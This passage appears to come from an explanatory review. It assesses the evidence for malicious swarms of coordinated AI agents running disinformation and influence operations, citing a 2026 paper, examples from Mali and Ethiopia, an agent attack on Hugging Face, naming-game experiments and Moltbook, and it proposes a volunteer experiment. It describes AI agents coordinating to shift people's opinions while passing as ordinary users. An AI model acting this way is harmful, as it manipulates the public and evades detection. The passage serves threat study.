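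Harm from coordinated groups of agents is still mostly a forecast. Schroeder and Badji (2026) state in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that is coordinated, persistent and adaptive. Under this definition, reports of people using AI to write their posts, or of an operator centrally managing a network of fake personas, are not evidence of swarms.

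Schroeder and Badji give Mali and Ethiopia as examples of places where conditions might favour swarms. In Mali, many actors compete to spread information and few gatekeepers check it. Ethiopia shows how digital influence can become part of a state's political strategy. Language models have less training text in African languages, which may make such campaigns less convincing there but may also make them harder to detect.

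Some of the necessary abilities have appeared separately. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents pursued a common project for days. In Ashery and colleagues' naming games, a committed minority could overturn a group's convention. Andrea Baronchelli worked on both that study and the paper on malicious swarms. But the minority only persuaded other language models to change a meaningless name, and the games did not test whether agents could change people's politics. On Moltbook, tens of thousands of agents produced very little joint work when nobody gave them a common goal.

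The lack of observed cases offers limited reassurance, because a successful swarm would look like a group of ordinary people. Researchers would learn more by measuring the effect directly. They could show one set of volunteers a discussion that includes coordinated agents, and another set a discussion that includes the same number of agents posting independently. If the volunteers' opinions shifted equally in both cases, the danger would come from easily produced, persuasive text and not from coordination.
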